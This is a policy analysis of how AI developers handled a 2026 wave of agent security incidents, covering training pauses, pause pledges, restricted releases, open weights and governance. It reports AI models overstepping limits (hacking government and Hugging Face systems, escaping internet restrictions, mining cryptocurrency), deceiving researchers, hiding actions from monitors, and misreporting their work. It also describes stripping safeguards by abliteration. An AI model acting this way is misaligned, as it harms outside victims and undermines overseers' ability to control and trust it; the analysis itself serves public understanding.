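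OpenAI had become much faster at noticing a problem than at acting on it. Less than a month before this alert, it had announced that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Either the responders overran that limit by about two hours, or OpenAI had defined the most severe category too narrowly to include this alert.

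OpenAI then stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. It also abandoned training the model involved, although the training process had correctly penalised the behavior. Condon (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on several US government websites over the summer. He counts the pause as OpenAI's second halt in three months.

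The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The public learned of the restart three weeks later.

Outsiders had no say in the decision, as far as OpenAI's account shows. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood published the results of a separate pilot review on 22 October. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

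### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches occurred during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, so at least three months passed before the public learned of the earliest one. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for breaches, or at least to disclose them. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that after the Hugging Face attack the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

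Although the incidents took place in outside testers' environments, Anthropic conceded in a later assessment that its own pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that some high-risk environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand, and others until better monitoring software was ready.

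Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* dates the move to early April, around the time Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos from the public. The move was a precaution against a capability Anthropic had seen coming, rather than a response to the breaches, which it disclosed months later.

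OpenAI's pauses were probably the larger ones. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the August post, judges Anthropic's training pause smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause. Outside investigators' findings on OpenAI were also public within about five weeks of the company coming forward, whereas Anthropic's outside review was still under way in late September. But nobody has shown that Anthropic ignored repeated warnings or left a known victim uninformed for weeks. A bigger failure called for a bigger response, so the size of a pause alone is weak evidence of which company is more careful.

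Too little is known about Meta's case to compare it with the others. Axios reports only that Meta said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. There is no such report about Google. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of similar but less severe incidents "across the industry". He names only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Google had an incident.

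### What silence can mean

The same problem arises with xAI and the Chinese and European developers. The best-known report from China appeared in a research paper, not an incident notice. *Unintended subgoals*, a web page on AI governance, quotes the paper on ROME, an Alibaba agent. During training, the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside address and used some of the computers it was running on to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's researchers published this without obvious pressure, which counts in their favour. But the quoted passage concerns misuse of the developer's own machines, so it is not closely comparable to the American break-ins.

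If DeepSeek, Mistral or xAI has no comparable incident on record, one possible reason is that none happened. A developer has fewer chances of such an accident if its agents are weaker or if it seldom runs them on hacking exercises. It may also have isolated them properly.

Another possibility is that something happened and the developer did not notice. Even OpenAI, which has far more money for monitoring than most of its rivals, got its first sign of the Medicare breach from a review of old records. Monitoring is harder still for developers of open-weight models. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral told Axios that businesses using its models decide how to deploy them and can add their own safety controls. Mistral can monitor its own training and tests, but it cannot see what agents built on its published weights do on a customer's machines.

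The developer may also have noticed and kept quiet. Kwon agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases. Many were failed attempts, and some came from tests that deliberately push a model to misbehave, so there were fewer break-ins than the total suggests. Most of the cases were not public, so the public record contains only a small part of what the companies have seen.

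A little arithmetic shows how much a rival should read into silence. Suppose that before hearing anything it thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has had a serious incident. If there was one, the developer has a 50% chance of detecting it and, having detected it, a 50% chance of disclosing it. An incident then becomes public with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, and the developer stays silent with probability 0.875. The chance that a silent developer has had an incident is

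(0.5 − 0.125) / 0.875 ≈ 0.43.

Silence barely changes the estimate. If detection and disclosure each had a 90% chance, the same calculation would give about 0.16. The numbers are invented, but the difference between them matters for coordination because a clean record reassures others only when the developer is known to look hard for problems and report what it finds.

Counting disclosed incidents is therefore a poor way to rank developers. OpenAI's list is long partly because its controls failed and partly because it is searching for incidents, which others may not have done. If rivals, customers and regulators punish every admission, they teach developers to search less. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, which would at least require developers that would prefer not to disclose incidents to do so too.

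### What the pause pledges required

Several companies had promised in advance to stop in certain circumstances, so in principle none of the summer's pauses depended on a developer's judgment alone. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered the twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. Nine had set conditions for halting a release, and eight had set conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had set both kinds of condition, while xAI had set conditions only for release.

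The terms of the pledges differed a good deal:

- Anthropic, under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, matched each capability threshold to a set of required safeguards.
- OpenAI undertook not to release a model at its High level until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level it required safeguards during development as well, whether or not it planned a release.
- Google DeepMind defined Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.
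- Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

The choice of baseline affects how well these promises hold up when a rival is less careful. Meta based its thresholds on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If another company has already released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's threshold may never apply. OpenAI measured help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measured it against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release cannot change either baseline.

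However, OpenAI had added another exception to its pledges well before 2026, this time to account for competition. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall danger.

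Axios reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused all four companies of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping these pledges. The reviewers grouped together different kinds of changes. Anthropic's is the clearest case, because the promise it removed had been the best-known part of its policy.

In August, OpenAI announced that it would further revise its framework to cover more of the training process. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* paraphrases the company as considering the original version, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

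The events of the summer partly support that. When OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. The Critical level was meant to trigger precautions like these. But a research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during the kind of test that OpenAI's framework relies on to measure danger. A threshold does little to prevent harm that occurs while the developer is still testing whether the model has crossed it.

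### Anthropic's condition

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) describe the change that drew the most attention. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

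In the two-developer game, Anthropic has promised to cooperate alone only when it would lose little by doing so. With a six-month lead, it could pause development for three months and still be ahead. If it were level with its rivals, it would fall behind from the first day of a pause, and the new policy lets it continue in that case.

There is a good case for saying so openly. If a company would not stop while a rival drew ahead, an unconditional pledge misleads everyone who relies on it, including governments that might otherwise have legislated. A lone pause could also leave the most capable models to whoever cares least about safety. Amodei (2026) argues similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that declining to build the technology may place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. His plan for pacing fits the new policy, because Anthropic commits on its own to letting in outside evaluators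 but leaves limits on the rate of progress to agreement among companies and governments.

The argument against this condition is that it lets the least careful developer influence whether the others have to pause. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of a competitor and considers that lead significant. If the competitor skips some safety testing and cuts the lead to one month, Anthropic is no longer obliged to pause, even though its model is just as dangerous as before. Amodei warns in the same essay of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, and this is one way such a race could proceed.

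The summer's pauses weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for developers to stop. Anthropic halted some of its training several months after it had dropped its unconditional pledge, so the weaker policy did not prevent a voluntary pause. OpenAI halted more and still began releasing Astra in early September. But these were partial pauses lasting weeks, and they fell in the same summer, so neither company was paused for long while its closest rival trained at full speed. They show that developers can manage a short pause. The old pledges mattered most for a long one, in which a developer might have to wait many months for a safeguard that nobody has invented yet.

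The honesty argument is a persuasive reason for Anthropic to give up a promise it did not expect to keep, but it is less persuasive as a defence of this particular replacement. If three developers, each a month behind the next, all promise to pause only with a three-month lead, and all find the same danger, none will stop because none has the lead. If each instead promised to pause provided that the other two did, a joint pause would at least be possible, as long as they could check on one another. A developer making that promise would be just as frank about competition and would not lose out if the others refused.

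Anthropic's condition is also hard for anyone else to check. The size of a lead depends on unreleased models that rivals keep secret, and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant enough to require a pause. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. They could examine that judgment if Anthropic made it part of their job, but they still couldn't see rivals' unreleased models unless those companies also let them in.

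## Which developers can restrict a model's release, and which cannot?

When a finished model looks dangerous, the developer has to decide who may use it, and its options depend on how it distributes its models. Anthropic could keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public because customers reach its models only through servers it controls. Zhipu gave up that option for GLM-5.3 when it published the weights.

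### Five degrees of access

The table runs from the strictest choice to the loosest.

| Degree | Control that remains | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| No use at all | Nobody can run the model unless someone steals the weights | Yes, unless the developer has deleted the weights |
| Internal use only | The developer chooses which staff and automated agents may run the model, and can log what they do | It can stop the use, but the research and code the model has produced remain |
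| Selected outside users | It vets organisations, sets contract terms and monitors use | It can cut partners off, but they keep what they have learned |
| Public service | It filters requests, checks identities for riskier uses and closes accounts | It can tighten the rules or withdraw the model, but users keep earlier outputs |
| Downloadable weights | It can set licence terms and withhold the next model | No |

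OpenAI chose the strictest degree of restriction in September 2026, when it abandoned the research model that had got around the limits on its internet access. Most cases are less strict, and a developer can apply two degrees to one model, for example by offering it to the public but reserving some functions for approved users.

Even a hosted release is only partly reversible. If a model has written an exploit for someone, closing that person's account does not remove the exploit. A competitor may also have used the service for distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

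Still, a developer that hosts its model can respond to new evidence. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can forbid harmful uses in a licence but cannot see who breaks the terms. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, for example by abliteration, in which they find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edit the weights to suppress it. Kumari reports that when Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3, its refusals weakened but it could still do most of its normal tasks.

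### The restricted releases of 2026

| Model | Who had access at first | How long the restriction lasted | What the company says it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff, then selected cyber defenders | About 15 weeks, from February to June | Much of a lead of several months |
| GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions | A small group of testers | From September, with tighter limits on its successor in November | No figure |
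| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public customers | OpenAI never released it, and launched a successor about seven weeks later | No figure |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google's staff, vetted cyber defenders, other trusted testers and government users | About two weeks | Nothing reported |

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on 24 February, according to the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards), as quoted in the forum post *joanv's shortform*. About six weeks later, Anthropic gave the first outside access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June the company made a Mythos-class model generally available, with stronger cyber safeguards. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in October that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

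Outsiders cannot measure that sacrifice. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without catastrophe, so the danger was exaggerated. If the two models were level by June, Anthropic had lost its lead in hacking, which fits Amodei's account. But the uneventful launch is poor evidence about what an unguarded release would have done, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with safeguards strong enough that FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for it.

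In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi accepts that the decisions Amodei cites came at substantial cost, and adds that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them. This seems fair, since a developer may have more than one reason to delay a product, and the public usually hears only the one that reflects best on the developer.

OpenAI restricted particular functions of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September 2026, the date of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

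OpenAI tightened these limits in November, when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Sol did so in 50.5%, so limiting only GPT-6.2 Astra would have left nearly the same ability open to anyone using Sol. OpenAI concedes that the stricter limits block some legitimate research and that both new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

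OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Limiting the release to trusted customers would not have solved this, because the problem was the model's own behavior.

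OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its work poorly. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. The system card's comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model may well be better than the one OpenAI shelved. But its reporting was worse than that of a model OpenAI was already selling, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not set a minimum standard that the next model had to meet.

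Google's restriction on Gemini 4 Argon was the shortest. Its Fairwind programme vets organisations and limits access to approved teams, and Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that members may not resell or share their access. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's product lead, said in Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* that starting with limited access gave Google more confidence and got the model to defenders sooner. Schenck (2026) writes in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that access would widen once Google was convinced the model was robust.

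Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to trusted testers for two weeks. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that paying developers, businesses and subscribers then got the model, while people using Gemini for free still had to wait. This shows that Google has a working system for limited access. But two weeks is close to ordinary product testing, so it is little evidence of whether Google would keep a model back for months while a rival pulled ahead.

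### What makes restraint possible

All of these restrictions depended on the developer hosting its own model. Hosting also lets a developer refuse particular customers. Constantin reports that Anthropic turns away companies controlled from China, and Amodei lists this among the choices that cost the company money.

Money makes a delay easier to survive. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and said it would start the initial training of its next one in January instead of November. Amodei describes "costly delays" in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but the company had raised $81 billion in its stock market listing eleven days earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches,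 a blog by a software developer, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so it is unclear how much of the rise had to do with the delay.

A developer doesn't need to be wealthy to hold back a potentially lucrative model, but doing so may leave it much smaller than its rivals. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a start-up of roughly 50 people, decided not to release the first version of Claude while it continued safety tests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT some three months later, and holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei said he suspected the decision was right but called it "not totally clear-cut".

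A developer can hold back a model more easily when it has others to sell. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same days that it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. Anthropic released updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, three weeks before it announced its pause. Tech Trenches argues that the pause cost Anthropic little, since everything that would bring in money that quarter was already on sale. It also notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original training date. The training delay is probably real, because Anthropic told investors about it in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, but how much the delay cost is much less certain.

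None of this helps if someone steals the weights, because a thief could run the model without filters or monitoring, much as if the developer had published it. Anthropic is using the delay partly to build new computing systems that better protect its weights, which suggests it did not consider the old ones secure enough for its next model.

Outsiders can get access to a restricted model without stealing its weights. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. A developer that limits a release therefore also needs staff to check applicants, recognise suspicious use and act on it quickly. Google and OpenAI can pay for that work, but a university or a small company would struggle to do it for thousands of applicants.

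### Developers that publish their weights

Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi have all made open weights part of their strategy. Alibaba and Xiaomi could probably still afford to withhold a model, because Alibaba runs a large cloud business and Xiaomi sells phones, home appliances and cars. Alibaba has already kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed. Mistral and DeepSeek depend more heavily on their models for their standing with customers.

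All four give up exclusive hosting when they publish a model, and they lose most other forms of control as a result. Any company with enough computing power can offer the same model, so the developer no longer knows who the users are and can't vet them. A developer that plans to give its weights away has little reason to protect them from theft. Other hosts can also charge less because they didn't pay for the training, which leaves the developer with less money to absorb a delay.

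Open-weight developers may also lose more than the leaders do by holding a model back. Customers who want the best available model will usually buy from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, while those who choose an open-weight model often do so for its price and independence. A developer that withholds its best model gives up its main advantage over stronger competitors. US export controls also limit the chips Chinese developers can buy, which makes it harder for them to serve a popular model worldwide. When people download the weights, they supply their own chips.

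### The argument over openness

The usual first argument for open weights is that users don't have to depend on a provider. The US government's block on Mythos in June 2026 made the risk of losing access to a hosted model more concrete. Independence from providers is a large part of Mistral's appeal in Europe.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi publish their models partly for commercial reasons. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that keeping technology secret gives a company only a temporary lead, while publishing it attracts talented people. Alibaba can sell computing power to people who build on its free models. Xiaomi can let outsiders find a model's faults before it uses the technology in its own products.

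There is also a safety argument for releasing weights. Outside researchers need the weights to study a model's internals, so developers that keep them private decide which researchers can do so. Selected-access programmes also leave out most defenders. A hospital or a small software firm is unlikely to be on Anthropic's or Google's list, but attackers may still target it. Even Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, grant that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit people securing their own systems.

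But attackers get the same tool on the same day. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that did not work on safeguarded Claude models. In another Anthropic test that Kumari describes, researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40.

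The flaws in that test were already public, so it bears on how quickly attackers can exploit a disclosed flaw. After a software company discloses a flaw and issues a fix, many users take days or weeks to install it. Most of them will have installed it in time if an expert needs a month to write an exploit, but almost none will if it takes eight hours and about $20. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws faster, but they also have to test the repairs and get them onto other people's machines.

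So the case for openness is persuasive for most models but weak for a new model that can reliably write exploits. The developer of such a model could meet much of the demand for openness by hosting it first, letting defenders use it, and publishing the weights some months later. Customers would still get a copy that nobody could take away. Mistral did something like this with Large 4, but for only about three weeks. Glasswing's partners had about two months before Anthropic made a Mythos-class model available to the public.

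### GPT-2 and the limits of acting alone

Open-weight developers can fairly reply that someone else will publish a similar model anyway. This happened to OpenAI in 2019, when it still published the weights of its models. In February it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August. OpenAI could not undo a release, but it could look for signs of misuse before deciding on the next.

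Outsiders set out to reproduce GPT-2 before OpenAI had released the full model. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had reproduced it and would publish his version. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent Brown University graduates, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They reasoned that others could do the same and that researchers needed such models to learn to detect machine-written text. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November.

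OpenAI had persuaded one potential publisher to hold back, but it had not persuaded everyone, and Gokaslan and Cohen published a comparable model. They judged the risks and benefits differently from OpenAI, and did not have to be reckless to publish.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus describes Anthropic's handling of Mythos as a repeat of what OpenAI did with GPT-2, noting that Amodei and other Anthropic founders had worked on the GPT-2 announcement. He complains that Anthropic called Mythos dangerous, then added some guardrails and sold it to anyone who could pay.

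His suspicion is reasonable, since a warning that a product is dangerous also advertises its power. But the evidence of danger is much stronger for Mythos Preview than it was for GPT-2. GPT-2's harm was only predicted, whereas Mythos Preview wrote working exploits in tests and helped defenders find thousands of real flaws. A limited release is also supposed to allow time to add guardrails before a public one.

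The GPT-2 comparison is a better guide to how long one developer's restraint can last. Outsiders matched GPT-2 about six months after OpenAI announced it. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although training a frontier model now costs far more than two graduates could raise. In both cases the developer could delay general access to the capability but not prevent it. The delay helps if defenders use it well, as Glasswing's partners did. It would achieve much less against a danger that nobody can patch in a few months, such as help with making a biological weapon.

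### Models that only the developer can use

A developer that restricts sales of a model can still use it internally. Google said that thousands of its employees were using Argon while the public did not have access, and it later credited the model with raising code submissions by its internal agents by more than 35%.

A developer that delays a model's release can lose part of its commercial lead but still gain ground in research, because using the model internally can help it build the next one sooner. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that employees informally estimated that Mythos made Anthropic's research around four times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the figure at 1.55 times. If the lower figure held throughout the 15 weeks between the first internal use and the June release, Anthropic's researchers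 did about 23 weeks' work. The true gain was probably smaller, because without Mythos they could have used Anthropic's next-best model.

The same post claims that Anthropic weakened Fable 5's machine-learning abilities so that competitors could not use it to speed up their own research, and later switched to less controversial methods. If so, rivals could reasonably see the restriction as a way to protect Anthropic's lead. They would then be less willing to copy Anthropic's limits on access, even where those limits also made the public safer.

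Release rules also do nothing about accidents with research models, such as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. It did this before widening its own use of GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi describes the controls on internal use as similar to those on outside users.

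Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work and has not said whether anyone will check or publish a log. The wait is also short compared with the 15 weeks that Anthropic's staff used Mythos before the public could.

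Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI says, in a list that Zvi reproduces, that the compliance framework Anthropic added alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei now wants legislation to require risk assessments for models that companies use only internally. Such a law would also cover developers that voluntarily delay releasing a product but let their own staff and agents use it from the first day.

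## Do governments, companies and nonprofits behave differently?

A rule a developer sets for itself, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, lasts only as long as the people in control want to keep it. Company directors answer to investors, nonprofit directors to their mission and donors, and directors of state laboratories to a government. If these differences strongly affected behavior, a rival could use a developer's legal form to predict what it would do.

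### Investors and revenue

Economic theory predicts that a company will spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders. Its shareholders collect the profit from an early release, while much of the damage from a misused model falls on people who are neither shareholders nor customers. Courts, insurers and customers can make the company bear some of that damage, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful.

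Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, is useful evidence of these pressures. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, companies have reason to be frank, but also to list every conceivable problem. General warnings are therefore less informative than specific ones.

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" attracted the most attention, but Amodei had said similar things for years. Nolan (2026) picks out more revealing details in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research,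 including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the research meant to detect the misalignment. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

Anthropic also warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. This risk is the shared downside in the two-developer game, and it gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want its rivals to be careful.

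The company's spending commitments create pressure in the opposite direction. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts them at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. At that rate, annual revenue would be $67.8 billion, slightly less than the amount due within 12 months, and the full commitments would equal about 13 years of revenue. They make sense only if Anthropic expects to grow several times larger.

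Anthropic could still survive a long pause, because it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing. But it must pay for much of its cloud capacity even if that capacity goes unused. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates more of its own research. Tech Trenches quotes the company telling investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

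Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, even though Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the company's public purpose could lead some investors to discount the stock. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. Buyers may have accepted that safety would cost them money, or they may not have believed it would cost much. If most of them held the second view, Anthropic has yet to find out how shareholders react to an expensive pause.

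### Anthropic's trust

One of Anthropic's two main defences against its investors is its status as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation said its public purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", a phrase that later certificates replace with humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026).

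Public benefit corporation status allows directors to sacrifice profit but rarely requires them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. Being harmed by a company's model doesn't give someone the right to bring such a suit. A company can also give up the status. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in 2023 but had dropped the status by May 2024.

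The stronger defence is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a single special share that elects four of the seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but it can replace the directors it elected with others who would dismiss him. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters through a company called Founder LLC. Public shareholders can't outvote the trust or the founders. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that investors must trust seven people to do the right thing, even though Anthropic says "we cannot assure you" that it will achieve its purpose.

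It is uncertain how much the trust would restrain those seven people. Zvi reports that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects it to provide good corporate governance but does not think of it as an AI safety body. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. The drug company executive has relevant experience of holding back products until tests are finished.

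There is no public record of Anthropic's trust overruling management. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause pledge in February 2026, so the trustees either agreed with the change or did not think it worth opposing. The arrangement protects careful leaders from impatient shareholders, but nobody has tested whether it would stop leaders who became less careful.

### OpenAI's charter and its restructuring

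OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, tried a more demanding form of protection. Its 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project is ahead in building artificial general intelligence, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

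If rivals believed such a promise, each would have less reason to rush. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough, whether it is close enough and what help to give, so a rival could hold OpenAI to very little. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had a lead of several months in the spring of 2026, yet OpenAI kept competing. That didn't necessarily break the promise, because OpenAI could answer that no project was within two years of the goal, or that it was as close as Anthropic.

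OpenAI began as a nonprofit but soon needed more money for computing. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment but capped the returns, at 100 times the original stake for the first investors. The nonprofit's board kept control and, in November 2023, used it to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many had been about to sell shares at a high price. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

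The board had the legal power to act, but it could not run a frontier developer without the staff. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they replaced the board majority over a safety dispute.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had negotiated conditions. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' returns, and a committee of the Foundation can halt a release. But the Foundation's wealth now depends largely on OpenAI's share price, so it would lose money if halting a release lowered that price.

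Critics of the restructuring expected it to make OpenAI less willing to sacrifice profit for safety. The record since then is mixed. OpenAI weakened its pause pledge before the restructuring was complete, and both of its training pauses in 2026 came afterwards. When the nonprofit had fuller control, OpenAI launched ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding Claude back. The models of 2026 were much more dangerous than ChatGPT, so the pauses don't prove that the new structure works better. But they are evidence against the view that a conventional company would never pause training.

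### One controlling founder or several

Some developers have a single person in charge, who can ignore investors altogether.

| Developer | Who can choose most of the directors | How |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A special share that elects four of seven |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Special appointment rights |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half of the votes at its parent, Alphabet |
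| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | A majority of the votes |
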